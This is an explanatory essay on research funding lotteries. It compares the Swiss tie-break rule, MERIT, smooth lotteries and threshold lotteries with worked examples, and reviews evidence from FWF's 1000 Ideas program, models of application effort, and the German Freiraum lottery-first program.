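An example with money for three grants shows how the Swiss rule differs from a threshold lottery. It uses scores instead of ranks, with 6 as the best, but the logic is the same.

| Proposal | Estimated score | Interval |
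|---|---|---|
| A | 5.6 | 5.2–6.0 |
| B | 5.0 | 4.8–5.2 |
| C | 4.7 | 4.4–5.0 |
| D | 4.6 | 4.3–4.9 |
| E | 3.9 | 3.6–4.2 |

C has the third-best score, 4.7, which sets the provisional funding line. A and B get grants because their intervals lie entirely above the line, and E does not because its interval lies entirely below it. The intervals of C and D both contain 4.7, so a lottery between them decides the last grant.

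A threshold lottery that admits every proposal scoring at least 4.5 would put A, B, C and D in one pool, each with a 75 percent chance of funding. One time in four, the funder would reject A, its best proposal, and fund D, whose interval lies entirely below A's. The Swiss rule can't produce this result, because it draws only among proposals whose intervals contain the funding line, and any two such intervals overlap.

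### Whether uncertainty justifies a draw

*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) proves that if the funder believes the model, some choice without a draw is always at least as good as drawing between C and D, even though nobody can be sure which of the two is better.

Once the scores are in, each of the finitely many possible sets of winners has an expected value under the model, however the funder defines value. A lottery assigns a probability to each set, so its expected value is a weighted average of theirs and can't exceed the highest. The funder can therefore do at least as well by choosing the set with the highest expected value.

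Suppose the intervals in the example are 50 percent credible intervals and the model's uncertainty about each score follows a bell curve. Then C has about a 56 percent chance of being better than D. A funder who always picks C is right about 56 percent of the time, while a funder who draws lots is right 50 percent of the time. Because the intervals overlap, the funder will often be wrong either way, but slightly more often with a draw. If C and D had exactly the same estimate, drawing lots would be as accurate as picking either one.

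The loss is tiny when the proposals are close. Drawing between C and D instead of funding C loses an average of 0.05 points on one grant. Goldberg and colleagues found the same when they simulated grant rounds with 350 proposals under the kind of model SNSF uses. The Swiss lottery picked about as many of the truly best proposals as a simple cutoff in the model's ranking did. Both did much better than a ranking by panel mean, so the benefit came from correcting for strict and lenient reviewers, not from the draw. Each simulated proposal got only about two reviews, so one strict reviewer could greatly lower its mean score. The correction matters less in SNSF's real panels, where almost every member scores almost every proposal.

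In addition to their case on accuracy, Heyard and colleagues argue that a draw spares panels long discussions that invite bias. The proof doesn't address that argument, but it does undercut the idea that the intervals alone justify a draw, because the model that produces them can also be used to identify which proposal is more likely to be better.

### Planning for the worst case

Goldberg and colleagues think that distrust of models of reviewer error gives funders a good mathematical reason to randomize. They argue that these models have performed poorly in practice, and that funders can't check the models' probabilities because they rarely learn which proposals really were best. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, meaning that a decision-maker cannot put probabilities on the possible outcomes.

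A funder in this position can still compare proposals by their intervals. If one proposal's interval lies entirely above another's, the first proposal is better. If the intervals overlap, either proposal could be better, and the funder does not guess which is more likely to be. The funder then sets each proposal's chance of winning so that, under the least favorable ranking the intervals allow, it funds as many of the truly best proposals as possible on average.

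In the example, A is certainly among the best three, since only B's interval reaches as high as A's. E is certainly not, since all the others lie above it. B, C and D overlap with one another, so any one of them could be the worst of the three. If the funder picks B and C along with A, in the worst case D is better than one of them, and only two of the three grants go to the best three proposals. If it instead gives B, C and D a two-thirds chance each, it funds 2.33 of the best three on average, whichever of B, C and D is the worst.

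Goldberg and colleagues' method, MERIT (Maximin Efficient Randomized Interval Top-k), gives this result for the example. With thousands of proposals, there are too many possible rankings to check one by one, so MERIT begins with a few constraints and computes the best chances. It then searches for a ranking under which those chances do worse than calculated, adds that ranking as a constraint, and repeats the process until no such ranking is left. On an ordinary laptop, it processed more than 11,000 conference papers in less than five minutes.

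MERIT's final step guarantees what Goldberg and colleagues call ex post validity. If one proposal's interval lies entirely above another's, the lower one can win only if the higher one also wins. "Ex post" means after the draw, when applicants can see who won. The step shifts chances from the lower proposal to the higher one until the higher one is certain to win or the lower one is certain to lose. A threshold lottery lacks ex post validity whenever A can lose while D wins. The Swiss rule has it but fails the worst-case test, because B's certain grant is wasted if B is the worst of B, C and D. In the example, the Swiss rule guarantees 2 of the best three, no better than a plain ranking.

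Whether MERIT is an improvement depends on how much information the funder is willing to ignore. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, B has about a 77 percent chance of being better than D, but MERIT gives them equal chances because their intervals overlap by a tenth of a point. When two 50 percent intervals of equal width just fail to overlap, the higher proposal has only about an 83 percent chance of being better, but MERIT treats that as a certainty. A funder who trusts the model has no reason to treat 77 percent as even odds or 83 percent as certainty, and distrust of the model is also some reason to doubt the intervals. Goldberg and colleagues point out, however, that intervals need not come from a model and can, for example, run from a proposal's lowest plausible score to its highest.

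The choice of interval, which expresses how uncertain a proposal's scores are, can matter more than the choice of lottery rule. Goldberg and colleagues applied MERIT and the Swiss rule to 353 SNSF proposals from 2020. With intervals from the kind of model SNSF uses, MERIT put 3.4 percent of the proposals in the draw and the Swiss rule put in 3.7 percent. With intervals that assumed only that missing scores lay somewhere on the scale, both rules put in 26.9 percent.

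### Small changes and large jumps

Funders adopt lotteries partly so that tiny differences in scores don't decide who wins, but the Swiss rule can be very sensitive to them. Suppose C's score in the example rises by 0.1, to 4.8, and its interval moves up with it. The funding line also moves to 4.8 and now touches the bottom of B's interval. B, which was certain of a grant, now enters a draw with C and D in which each has a two-thirds chance. D's chance rises from one-half to two-thirds, although reviewers' opinions of B and D haven't changed.

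In *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026), the same researchers, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, propose a rule that avoids such jumps. They call a lottery smooth if a small change in one review can cause only a small change in everyone's chances. If one reviewer changes a score by δ, the changes in applicants' chances add up to at most L times δ, where L is a limit the funder sets in advance.

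Their Clipped Linear Lottery raises a proposal's chance of funding in a straight line with its score, between limits of zero and 100 percent. The funder chooses the slope, then shifts the line until the chances add up to the number of grants. With a slope of one, where an extra point of score adds 100 percentage points, the five proposals get chances of 100, 90, 60, 50 and 0 percent. If C's score rises by 0.1, its chance rises by about 7 percentage points, and the chances of B and D each fall by about 3.

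The table compares the rules on the original example. The last column gives the average number of the three truly best proposals that each rule funds in the worst case.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Average score of winners | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the three top scores | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 5.10 | 2.00 |
| Threshold lottery at 4.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 | 4.98 | 2.25 |
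| Swiss rule | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 5.08 | 2.00 |
| MERIT | 100% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 0 | 5.04 | 2.33 |
| Clipped Linear Lottery, slope 1 | 100% | 90% | 60% | 50% | 0 | 5.07 | 2.10 |

Funding the top scores gives the highest average, which follows from the proof if the scores are the best available estimates. The largest gap between the rules is only 0.12 points.

The instability also appears in real data. Using the 353 SNSF proposals and assuming that only 10 percent would be funded, Goldberg and colleagues looked for the one-point change in a single review that would most alter applicants' chances. It changed one proposal's chance by 92 percentage points under the Swiss rule and by 47 under MERIT. These figures overstate the problem at SNSF, which funds around 30 percent of project proposals and calculates its intervals differently. With a third of proposals funded, the largest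 change was 52 points under the Swiss rule and 57 under MERIT. Under a plain ranking with a strict cutoff, a proposal's chance can change by 100 points, so these lotteries are still steadier, but sometimes not by much.

A larger budget can also lower an applicant's chance of funding. In a 2025 paper, Goldberg and colleagues reproduced the Swiss selection and found that raising the number of grants from 89 to 90 cut some proposals' chances from 75 to about 52 percent, because the funding line moved and changed which competitors were certain to be funded. MERIT has the same defect, and they prove that no rule can avoid it and still be best in the worst case. Under the Clipped Linear Lottery, a larger budget never reduces anyone's chance.

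A flatter line makes the rule smoother but gives more grants to proposals with lower scores. With k grants, n proposals and a slope of w, the total loss in score compared with funding the top k is at most k(1 − k/n)/4w. In the example, this limit is 0.3 points over three grants, and the actual loss is 0.08. Goldberg and colleagues prove that no equally smooth rule can have a much lower worst-case loss when few proposals win.

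Smoothness can also conflict with ex post validity. If the intervals are very narrow and don't overlap, ex post validity requires the funder to follow the ranking exactly, so a tiny change in a score can turn a certain grant into a certain rejection. MERIT uses only the order of the intervals, while the Clipped Linear Lottery assumes that a point of score means about the same thing everywhere on the scale. Goldberg and colleagues have not tested the smooth version with real reviewers or applicants, who might find "your chance was 60 percent" harder to accept than an equal draw.

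### Reasons that don't depend on picking better proposals

The proof assumes that a funder cares only about which proposals win and how good they are, but a funder may also care about how it treats applicants. C and D are only a tenth of a point apart, so the argument that equal claims deserve equal chances applies better to them than to a whole pool of fundable proposals. A funder who accepts this argument knowingly gives up a little expected quality.

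SNSF's main argument for the draw is that it prevents bias. When panel members can't separate two proposals on the merits, their unconscious preferences about an applicant's background or a risky idea may decide the matter. Always funding the higher score would also prevent this, but the small difference in scores may itself be partly due to bias. A group of applicants whom reviewers consistently mark down by a tenth of a point would lose every near-tie under a strict ranking but only half of them under a draw. A model could correct for such a bias only if the funder had measured it.

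Drawing lots may also save time. The UK government's Metascience Unit, which Goldberg and colleagues quote, says that panelists can "agree to disagree" about applications near the funding line and leave the decision to chance. A strict ranking could save the same time, but panelists may find it easier to stop arguing when a draw will settle the matter than when the decision rests on a hundredth of a point. Nobody seems to have measured how much time SNSF's panels save.

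A draw is also more candid, because the losers learn, as in New Zealand, that their proposals were good enough to fund. SNSF says applicants in the trial mostly accepted such decisions, but Heyard and colleagues report that the foundation had received no reactions from applicants, positive or negative. Silence from at most a few dozen people is weak evidence of approval, but it suggests that the trial didn't cause the public embarrassment Egger feared.

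Funders also use draws to compare similar winners and losers afterward, or to encourage applicants to submit riskier ideas. A draw that decides about one application in twenty can do little for either purpose, because the comparison groups are small and applicants' odds barely change.

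## Whether a lottery reaches proposals that the first screening rejects

Many supporters of lotteries also hope they will get more unconventional research funded. A tie-break lottery decides too few applications to have much effect on this. A threshold lottery could do more, but only if unconventional proposals pass the first screening.

### The argument from unconventional work

*Mavericks and Lotteries* (Avin, 2018) reviews how scholars in several fields, including philosophy of science, independently arrived at the idea of funding science by lottery. It discusses three programs that draw lots to encourage novel ideas: Explorer Grants, "Experiment!" and Seed Projects, part of the New Zealand research effort Science for Technological Innovation. The best-known proposal from working scientists is the threshold lottery that Fang and Casadevall (2016) recommend in *Research Funding*.

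The argument for lotteries starts from the premise that panels can't accurately rank good proposals by merit. The evidence on noise in review supports this, at least for narrow groups of strong proposals.

It then assumes that reviewers are biased against unconventional work and that scarce money makes the bias worse. Fang and Casadevall argue that low funding lines magnify reviewers' biases in general. If a funder can pay for only the top tenth of proposals, a proposal needs enthusiasm from nearly every reviewer, and losing half a point for an odd method usually means rejection. If it can pay for the top half, many proposals can lose half a point and still be funded.

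The draw itself ignores scores, so reviewers' dislike of an odd method can't hurt a proposal that is already in the pool.

A lottery can fund more unconventional work only if unconventional proposals reach the draw. This premise is weak because reviewers decide which proposals enter, and their caution was the reason for wanting a lottery. A threshold lottery moves the point where that caution matters from the funding line down to the threshold. This helps a proposal that loses half a point and still clears the threshold, but not one that the same loss pushes below it, and speculative proposals are especially at risk of being pushed below.

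Theoretical work on lotteries doesn't settle whether they reach proposals that the first screening rejects. Avin (2018), in *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds*, reports that in some models a community of scientists discovers more significant truths when a funder allocates money at random than when it relies on peer review. He adds that the models are fairly abstract. Even if the models are right, their results may not apply to a program in which peer reviewers choose who enters the draw.

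Advocates of lotteries often assume that the first screening is reliable. CoARA's *Assessment lotteries* (2026), a guide from a coalition of organizations that want to reform research assessment, suggests that a final draw lets reviewers spend their time on "what they are good at," which is telling proposals that deserve funding from those that don't. But a reviewer who is good at spotting weak work may still mistake an unfamiliar good idea for a poor one.

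### A safe proposal and a divisive one

Suppose five reviewers score proposals from 1 to 5, where 5 is best, and every proposal with a mean score of at least 3.5 enters the draw. A safe proposal scores 4, 4, 4, 3 and 4, for a mean of 3.8. A divisive one scores 5, 5, 2, 2 and 2, for a mean of 3.2. If there are 10 awards and 40 proposals in the pool, the safe proposal has a 25 percent chance of funding, while the divisive one is excluded from the draw because its mean is below the cutoff.

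If at least ten proposals in the pool scored above 3.8, an ordinary ranking would have rejected both proposals. The lottery raises the safe proposal's chance from zero to 25 percent and leaves the divisive one's at zero. It helps proposals that most reviewers thought were fairly good, which may include some mildly unconventional ones.

The funder could lower the threshold to 3.0. If that doubles the pool to 80, each proposal, including the divisive one, has a 12.5 percent chance. The safe proposal's chance falls by half, and on average five of the ten awards go to proposals that scored below 3.5. Most of the 40 added proposals probably didn't divide the reviewers, since scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4 also average 3.2. If only 4 of the 40 are divisive, they receive half an award between them on average, while the other 36 receive four and a half.

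A funder can reach divisive proposals with less effect on other proposals' chances by selecting them for being divisive. If it keeps the threshold at 3.5 but also admits any proposal with at least two top scores, the same four proposals enter a pool of 44. Each has a 23 percent chance, and together they win about 0.9 awards on average. The safe proposal's chance drops by only about two percentage points. A golden ticket goes further, since one enthusiastic reviewer is enough. But both rules reward disagreement among reviewers, which may be only noise.

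Replacing scores with votes helps only sometimes. If a score of 4 or 5 counts as a yes vote and the majority decides, the divisive proposal loses by two votes to three. On a three-member panel like those for Explorer Grants, where two yes votes are enough, it passes only if both enthusiasts are on the panel. If a funder picked three of these five reviewers at random, that would happen three times in ten.

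Holding the draw earlier doesn't help either. In lottery-first selection, the divisive proposal might win the right to submit a full application, but it still has no chance of an award if an ordinary panel then gives it the same scores and funds only proposals with higher means.

### The Austrian screening

The best evidence on how this works in practice comes from 1000 Ideas, a program the Austrian Science Fund (FWF) set up for radically new research that its ordinary grants were unlikely to support. FWF commissioned an evaluation from the consulting firm Technopolis, and Vingre, Machado and colleagues published it in April 2026 as *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program*. In five calls from 2020 to 2025, FWF funded 107 of 1,135 applications, or 9.4 percent. The grants average about €150,000 and last up to two years. Applications are about seven pages long and anonymous.

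Two members of FWF's Scientific Board first score each application from 1 to 5 on its potential to transform a field and on its approach, including what the project could teach if it failed. Applications whose mean score reaches a cutoff go into Group A. The cutoff varies between 3.75 and 4.0 depending on how generous the scores are that year. Applications below it go into Group B if the two reviewers' scores differ by more than two points, and into Group C otherwise. In one recent call with around 220 applications, 50 to 60 were in Group A, about 10 in Group B and the rest in Group C.

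Two members of an international jury must review every application in Group A. Jurors may also volunteer to review applications from the other two groups and propose them for discussion. The jury then decides which proposals are worthy of funding and recommends some of this pool for immediate awards. The Board draws about the same number of winners from the rest of the pool, using sealed letters. Applicants who lose the draw may resubmit in the next call, but those who never reached the pool may not.

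Vingre has described the Board's step as a plausibility screening, but it works much like a ranking by mean score, with a higher bar than the 3.5 in the example. Group B is the exception. Suppose two of the five reviewers in the example, chosen at random, screened the divisive proposal and each gave it a single overall score. It would have a one in ten chance of getting both enthusiasts and landing in Group A, a six in ten chance of getting a 5 and a 2 and landing in Group B, and a three in ten chance of getting two skeptics and landing in Group C. The safe proposal would have a six in ten chance of reaching Group A and would otherwise fall into Group C, because a 4 and a 3 average only 3.5.

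Group B therefore flags many proposals that would rank low on a plain average, but the flag helps only if a juror chooses to look. With only two readers, the result also depends heavily on luck. Reviewers told Vingre and colleagues that ideas outside their field often seemed more exciting but were harder to evaluate, and that they judged ideas close to their field more critically because they could see the limits. An unconventional proposal may therefore do better with readers who know less about it.

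### What the evaluation found

Vingre and colleagues surveyed 102 grantees, of whom 62 percent replied, and 848 unsuccessful applicants, of whom 29 percent replied. They also interviewed 15 people and compared publication records with those of researchers who had applied for FWF's standard grants, called Principal Investigator projects.

#### Self-rated risk

The survey gives the most direct evidence on whether risky proposals survive the screening. Of the applicants whom FWF had funded outright, 57 percent strongly agreed that their idea was risky and had a significant chance of failure, compared with 46 percent of those who had entered the draw and 40 percent of those whom reviewers had rejected earlier. So there is no sign that reviewers screened out the proposals that applicants thought were riskiest.

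This evidence is weaker than it looks. Only 30 respondents had been funded outright, so even the largest gap could be due to chance, and grantees may be more willing than unsuccessful applicants to call their idea a gamble. Other answers point slightly the other way. Unsuccessful applicants were a little more likely than grantees to say strongly that their project challenged core assumptions in their field (38 against 31 percent) or offered new interdisciplinary perspectives (49 against 40 percent). None of these answers show whether reviewers disagreed about a proposal, since reviewers can all agree that a risky idea is worth funding.

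#### Past citations and novelty

The evaluation's boldest claim is that the lottery changes what FWF funds. According to Vingre's summary for the Research on Research Institute, funding decisions under the lottery depend less on applicants' past citations and more on signs of novelty in their earlier work. The claim is based on a statistical model of 792 applications that relates each applicant's earlier publications to whether the application succeeded.

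Among applications that entered the draw, a one-standard-deviation rise in past citations went with a 16-point drop in the chance of winning. The same rise in a measure of how unusually an applicant's papers combined fields went with a 10.5-point increase. In a fair draw, nothing about an applicant should predict who wins among proposals in the same pool, so the pattern is probably either chance in a small group or a product of something else, such as odds that differed from year to year. One estimate in the same set implausibly implies that a one-standard-deviation rise in an index of how disruptive an applicant's papers were raised the chance of winning by 53 points. Vingre and colleagues call these results only indicative because few applications reached the pool.

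The results for applications that never entered the draw, which reviewers had either rejected or funded outright, are more useful here. Past citations made no detectable difference to these decisions, as one would expect when reviewers can't see names. But a one standard deviation increase in unusual combinations of fields was associated with a 2 percentage point lower chance of an outright award. This is a large effect, since FWF funds only about one application in twenty outright, and it fits the complaint that reviewers are cautious even in a program designed to avoid caution.

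The drop still doesn't show that unconventional applicants failed at the first screening. The model predicts who won, not who reached the pool, so the same drop would appear if reviewers had sent these applicants to the draw instead of funding them outright. The model also measures researchers' earlier papers, and a researcher with a conventional record can propose something unconventional. Comparing the proposals of everyone who reached the pool with those of everyone who didn't would give much better evidence.

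#### The spread of results

A program that funds long shots should have more great successes and more failures than an ordinary one. Vingre and colleagues tested this using citations to researchers' papers after the funding decision, adjusted for each researcher's usual level and for general trends. The standard deviation of these adjusted citations was 3.01 for 1000 Ideas grantees and 2.45 for winners of FWF's standard grants, a statistically significant difference.

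Unsuccessful applicants to 1000 Ideas, however, had a standard deviation of 2.97, almost the same as the grantees. Most of the extra spread seems to come from who applies, not from how FWF selects among them. The comparison also combines outright winners with lottery winners, so it can't isolate the effect of the draw. It covers only the 363 applications to 1000 Ideas with three years of publication data on both sides of the decision.

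After the award, grantees' papers combined fields in somewhat more unusual ways than unsuccessful applicants' papers did, by about a sixth of a standard deviation, but were not cited detectably more on average.

#### Missed aims

When the evaluators asked grantees whether they had met a failure, such as a main approach or hypothesis that the data didn't support, 12 of 56 (21 percent) said yes. Vingre's summary rounds this up to about a quarter. Another 25 said the question didn't apply yet because their project was still running. Excluding them, 12 of 31 (39 percent) reported a failure. Some of these projects were evidently risky, but the evaluators didn't ask holders of standard grants the same question, and plenty of ordinary research also fails to confirm its main hypothesis.

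Applicants had mixed feelings about the draw. Among grantees, 54 percent associated it with better opportunities for risky research and 46 percent with a greater danger of funding weak projects. Among unsuccessful applicants, the figures were 42 and 51 percent.

### Screening out only the unsound

One response is for reviewers to reject only proposals with a definite flaw, such as a method that can't answer the question, and admit the rest to the lottery, however unlikely they seem to work. A poor score can mean either that the experiment has no usable control or that the reviewer doesn't believe the premise, and only the first would count against a proposal.

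FWF's criterion about learning from failure points in this direction. A skeptic who is sure that an idea is wrong can still agree that the proposed test would show whether it is. But some of FWF's reviewers found it hard to distinguish bold ideas from implausible ones, especially in unfamiliar fields. If reviewers often object to both sound unconventional proposals and unsound ones, a screen that admits more of the sound ones will also admit more of the unsound ones.

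In a made-up example, a funder receives 100 applications, of which 20 are sound and unconventional, 50 are sound and conventional, and 30 are unsound. Three reviewers assess each application independently. Each reviewer has an 80 percent chance of objecting to an unsound proposal, a 50 percent chance for a sound unconventional one, and a 20 percent chance for a sound conventional one. The funder then draws 10 winners from the proposals that pass this screening. The table compares rejecting a proposal when at least two reviewers object with rejecting it only when all three do.

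| Type of proposal | Applications | In the pool, two objections reject | In the pool, three objections reject | Average awards, two objections reject | Average awards, three objections reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, unconventional | 20 | 10.0 | 17.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Sound, conventional | 50 | 44.8 | 49.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| Unsound | 30 | 3.1 | 14.6 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

If a proposal is rejected only when all three reviewers object, the number of unconventional proposals in the pool nearly doubles, but they win only about 0.4 more awards. Unsound proposals win more than 1.2 additional awards. The pool grows from 58 to 82 proposals, so each has a lower chance of an award, which cancels much of the benefit to unconventional work.

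The trade-off improves if reviewers are good at spotting real flaws. If each reviewer had a 95 percent chance of objecting to an unsound proposal, the three-objection rule would give 2.5 awards to unconventional proposals and 0.6 to unsound ones. So the case for a lenient screen depends on whether reviewers can tell an unsound proposal from one they merely doubt. Before relying on the rule, a funder could test this by having reviewers screen past proposals, some with known flaws.

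FWF's grants are also small enough, at about €150,000 each, that it can afford to fund a few projects that turn out to be hopeless. It protects researchers by requiring grantees to hold at least a half-time job at an Austrian institution and by not paying for PhD students. A lenient screen would be much harder to defend for grants of several million euros.

Vingre and colleagues recommend changing the first screening, but for a different reason. Austria is small, so Board members can sometimes guess who wrote an anonymous application. They suggest that FWF staff or a small group of international reviewers do the filtering instead. In their most detailed version, international reviewers would score each proposal or advise whether to advance it, and a small group would use this input to produce a ranked shortlist. That could prevent favoritism, but a proposal that divides reviewers would still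 have to rank high enough to make the shortlist.

In its published response, FWF says it will keep 1000 Ideas as a separate program if its 2027–2029 budget allows, and that it is looking into using a larger pool of international reviewers. More reviewers would improve the odds that someone understands an unfamiliar method. But if FWF used them to collect more scores per proposal and still applied its cutoff to the mean, the divisive proposal in the example would go from a one-in-ten chance of reaching Group A with two readers to no chance with all five.

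## Application effort, and whether lotteries attract more proposals

Applicants spend most of the hours that go into a grant competition, and a lottery gives each of them less reason to polish a proposal. But if applying becomes easier, more people may apply, so the total effort may not fall.

### Competing by polishing

Gross and Bergstrom (2018), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, treat a grant round as what economists call a contest, in which people give up something they can't get back for a chance at a prize. Each researcher knows the value of their project idea, but the funder doesn't. The researcher decides how strong a proposal to write. A stronger proposal takes more time, but a strong proposal is easier to write for a better idea, which is why proposals help a funder find good ideas. Time spent on the proposal is time the researcher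 would otherwise have spent on science. Gross and Bergstrom assume that planning improves the project enough to make up for a third of the lost science, and they count the rest as waste.

In the simplest case, reviewers rank proposals perfectly. Suppose the best idea is worth 100, the worst is worth 25, and weak ideas are more common than strong ones. These are Gross and Bergstrom's baseline assumptions with the values multiplied by 100. If the funder can pay for 15 percent of the ideas, the weakest winning idea is worth 71. Researchers just below that level would write slightly stronger proposals to win, so the strength needed to win rises until the researcher with the weakest winning idea wastes effort worth 71 to gain 71. Those with better ideas reach the same strength with less effort. On average, each grant supports a project worth 81 and takes applicants effort worth 63, for a net gain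 of 18.

If the funder could pay for 45 percent of the ideas, the average project would be worth only 66, but the waste would fall to 38 and the net gain would rise to 28. When there is only one award for a very large number of applicants, the waste equals the value of the project, so science is no better off than with no grant.

Gross and Bergstrom chose these numbers to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from data. The result is less bleak when reviewers are less accurate, because the best applicants stop polishing their proposals once reviewers can't see the difference. The result is worse when a grant also brings prestige that helps a researcher win promotion. Everyone then works harder on proposals but the same people win, and when money is scarce the program can leave science worse off overall.

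Two cases suggest that shorter forms alone don't reduce applicants' workload. In 2014, Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council halved the length of its project grant application, and researchers spent more time on their applications. In 2012, two NSF biology divisions replaced two rounds of full proposals a year with one round that had a preliminary stage. The change did not meaningfully reduce applicants' total workload, and NSF later dropped it. Gross and Bergstrom conclude that effort depends on what a grant is worth and how many there are, not on the format of the proposal.

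### What a draw changes

Suppose the same funder can pay for 15 percent of the ideas and enters the best 45 percent in a lottery. Each proposal in the lottery then has a one-in-three chance of funding, so a place in it is worth a third of a grant, and applicants put in a third of the effort they would if every place guaranteed a grant.

| | Fund the top 15% | Draw among the top 45% |
|---|---|---|
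| Weakest idea with a chance | 71 | 50 |
| Average value of a funded project | 81 | 66 |
| Average waste per grant | 63 | 38 |
| Net gain per grant | 18 | 28 |

The lottery funds less valuable projects, but the effort it saves outweighs the value lost. Gross and Bergstrom prove that the net gain per grant depends on the share of applicants admitted to the pool, not on the share who win. A lottery with two or three tiers, in which better proposals get better odds, falls between a ranking and a simple draw on both the value of the funded projects and the effort wasted.

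Researchers with the best ideas lose when a lottery replaces the competition. Someone with an idea worth 100 gains about 50 from the competition, after subtracting wasted effort, but can expect only about 25 from the lottery. The savings go to researchers with good but not outstanding ideas.

Whether a lottery reduces applicants' work also depends on how high the threshold for entering it is. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) shows that an organizer who can observe effort perfectly and wants to maximize it should set a threshold and award prizes at random above it. A draw removes the reason to do more than meet the threshold, but meeting a high one can still take a lot of work. This fits with most Explorer Grant applicants reporting that the lottery made no difference to the time they spent.

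### How much of the effort is waste

Myers (2022), in *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests*, questions whether time spent on proposals is mostly lost to science. He analyzed a survey of 2,640 US professors, who expected to spend about seven hours a week, or 15 percent of their working time, raising money. Among those who expected similar funding, professors who planned to spend more time on fundraising did not plan to do significantly less research. Teaching and administration cut into research time much more. Myers attributes this to proposal writing improving the idea, which then leads to more research. He also cites a survey in which federal grant applicants said that about 38 percent of their preparation time contributed directly to their scholarship, close to the third that Gross and Bergstrom assume.

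The evidence is suggestive at best. The professors were forecasting how they would spend their time, only about 3 percent of those invited completed the survey, and people with exciting ideas may plan more of both activities. Myers tries to correct for the last problem but acknowledges that he can't rule it out. Even if he is right, working out a method for the first draft probably improves the science more than a fifth revision does. A threshold lottery mainly discourages later revisions, while a draw before the writing also means that the losers don't write a first draft and miss whatever they would have learned from it.

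### Easier applications bring more applicants

Gross and Bergstrom assume a fixed set of researchers and ideas. If easier applications attract people who would not otherwise have applied, the savings in effort can disappear.

Suppose a funder offers ten awards, each worth 100 days of work to the winner, and an application takes 20 days. People keep applying until the chance of winning falls to 20 percent, where the expected gain of 20 days equals the effort. By then, 50 people have applied and spent 1,000 days in total. If a lottery cuts the effort to 5 days per application, people keep applying until the chance falls to 5 percent, so 200 apply and the total is still 1,000 days.

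With K awards worth V days each and an application that takes c days, entry stops at KV/c applicants. Their total effort is KV days, the full value of the awards, however long an application takes.

Reviewers fare worse. The table assumes that each proposal gets three reviews of four hours each, in eight-hour working days.

| Days per application | Applicants | Chance of an award | Applicants' days | Reviewers' days |
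|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 20% | 1,000 | 75 |
| 5 | 200 | 5% | 1,000 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 3,000 |

This result depends on free entry, where anyone can apply and someone else is always willing to, and on all applicants having the same costs, chances and rewards. If only 80 people are eligible and applying takes 5 days, all 80 apply and spend a total of 400 days rather than 1,000. If ideas differ in quality, a bar keeps out the people with the weakest ones. In the Gross and Bergstrom example, three times as many researchers write proposals under the lottery, but total waste still falls by about 40 percent.

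Real funders fall somewhere between these cases, and published application counts from before and after a lottery began are scarce. The Volkswagen Foundation received 594 applications in the first "Experiment!" round with a draw, slightly below the programme's average of about 630 over all eight calls, so there was no immediate rush. Explorer Grants had a lottery from the start, but applicants may have responded to the odds. Applications fell from 116 to 24 after a round in which only three people won, and rose from 34 to 60 after one in which 11 did. With numbers this small, other causes could explain the changes.

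### Limiting who may apply

A funder can make applications easier without receiving more of them by capping the number of proposals. If it caps the 5-day applications in the example at 50, applicants spend 250 days in total and each has a 20 percent chance of funding. The funder then has to decide who gets to apply. Taking the first 50 proposals makes applicants rush to submit. Giving each university a quota shifts the selection, and much of the work it involves, to the universities, whose internal choices can add biases of their own.

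A limit per person is easier to run but less effective. It has no effect in the example, where everyone submits one proposal, because it restricts only people who submit many. NIH (2025) reported evidence that AI tools had enabled some lead researchers to submit more than 40 applications in one round. Since September 2025 it has accepted at most six a year from each, a limit it expected to affect relatively few people. The cap still applies in the 2027 funding cycle, according to UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*.

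Another option is to make rejected applicants sit out the next round. Azrieli (2024), in *Temporary exclusion in repeated contests*, models researchers who get a new idea of random quality each year. Someone with a mediocre idea might hold it back, because a rejection would prevent them from submitting a better one next year. Unlike a submission fee, this deterrent grows with the size of the awards. Azrieli proves that when awards are valuable enough, exclusion keeps the weakest ideas out of the competition. It also keeps out some excellent ideas because the researchers who have them are sitting out, so funding shifts from the best and worst ideas toward those of middling quality. Very long bans backfire because they leave so few people eligible that nearly all of them can apply and win. A policy like this seems a poor fit for speculative proposals, whose authors have the most reason to fear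 rejection.

### A draw before the writing

Lottery-first selection allocates the limited places by chance. Suppose that in the example the funder asks for a one-day outline, draws 25 people to write 20-day proposals, and has reviewers choose ten winners. A place is worth 20 days on average, because a 40 percent chance of winning 100 days is worth 40 days and the proposal takes 20 days to write. With free entry, 500 people submit outlines, and applicants' total effort is again 1,000 days, half on outlines and half on proposals. If only 200 people are interested, the total drops to 700 days. Reviewers are certain to gain, because they read 25 proposals no matter how many people enter.

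The main evidence comes from a German program, Freiraum ("open space"), which funds new approaches to university teaching. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) covers three Freiraum rounds. In 2022 the foundation that runs the program took full proposals in order of arrival and stopped at 600. In 2023 and 2024 it asked for 1,500-character outlines and drew 500 of them by lot. The winners had seven weeks to write a 9,000-character proposal, which two academics and a student reviewed. The Danish Villum Foundation uses a very similar procedure.

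| | 2022, first come, first served | 2023, lottery first | 2024, lottery first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 655 | 4,918 | 6,033 |
| Applicants invited to write a full proposal | n/a | 534 | 500 |
| Applicants funded | 234 | 174 | 152 |
| Women among applicants | 40.8% | 44.7% | 45.1% |
| Women among those funded | 38.0% | 46.6% | 47.4% |

Applicant numbers rose more than sevenfold when the lottery began, but the 2022 figure depended on when the foundation closed the portal, so it doesn't measure how many people wanted to apply. The 23 percent rise from 2023 to 2024 is a better comparison, and it happened even though only 3.5 percent of the 2023 applicants had won funding. More than 280,000 people were eligible, so the program was far from running out of potential applicants.

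#### Women's share

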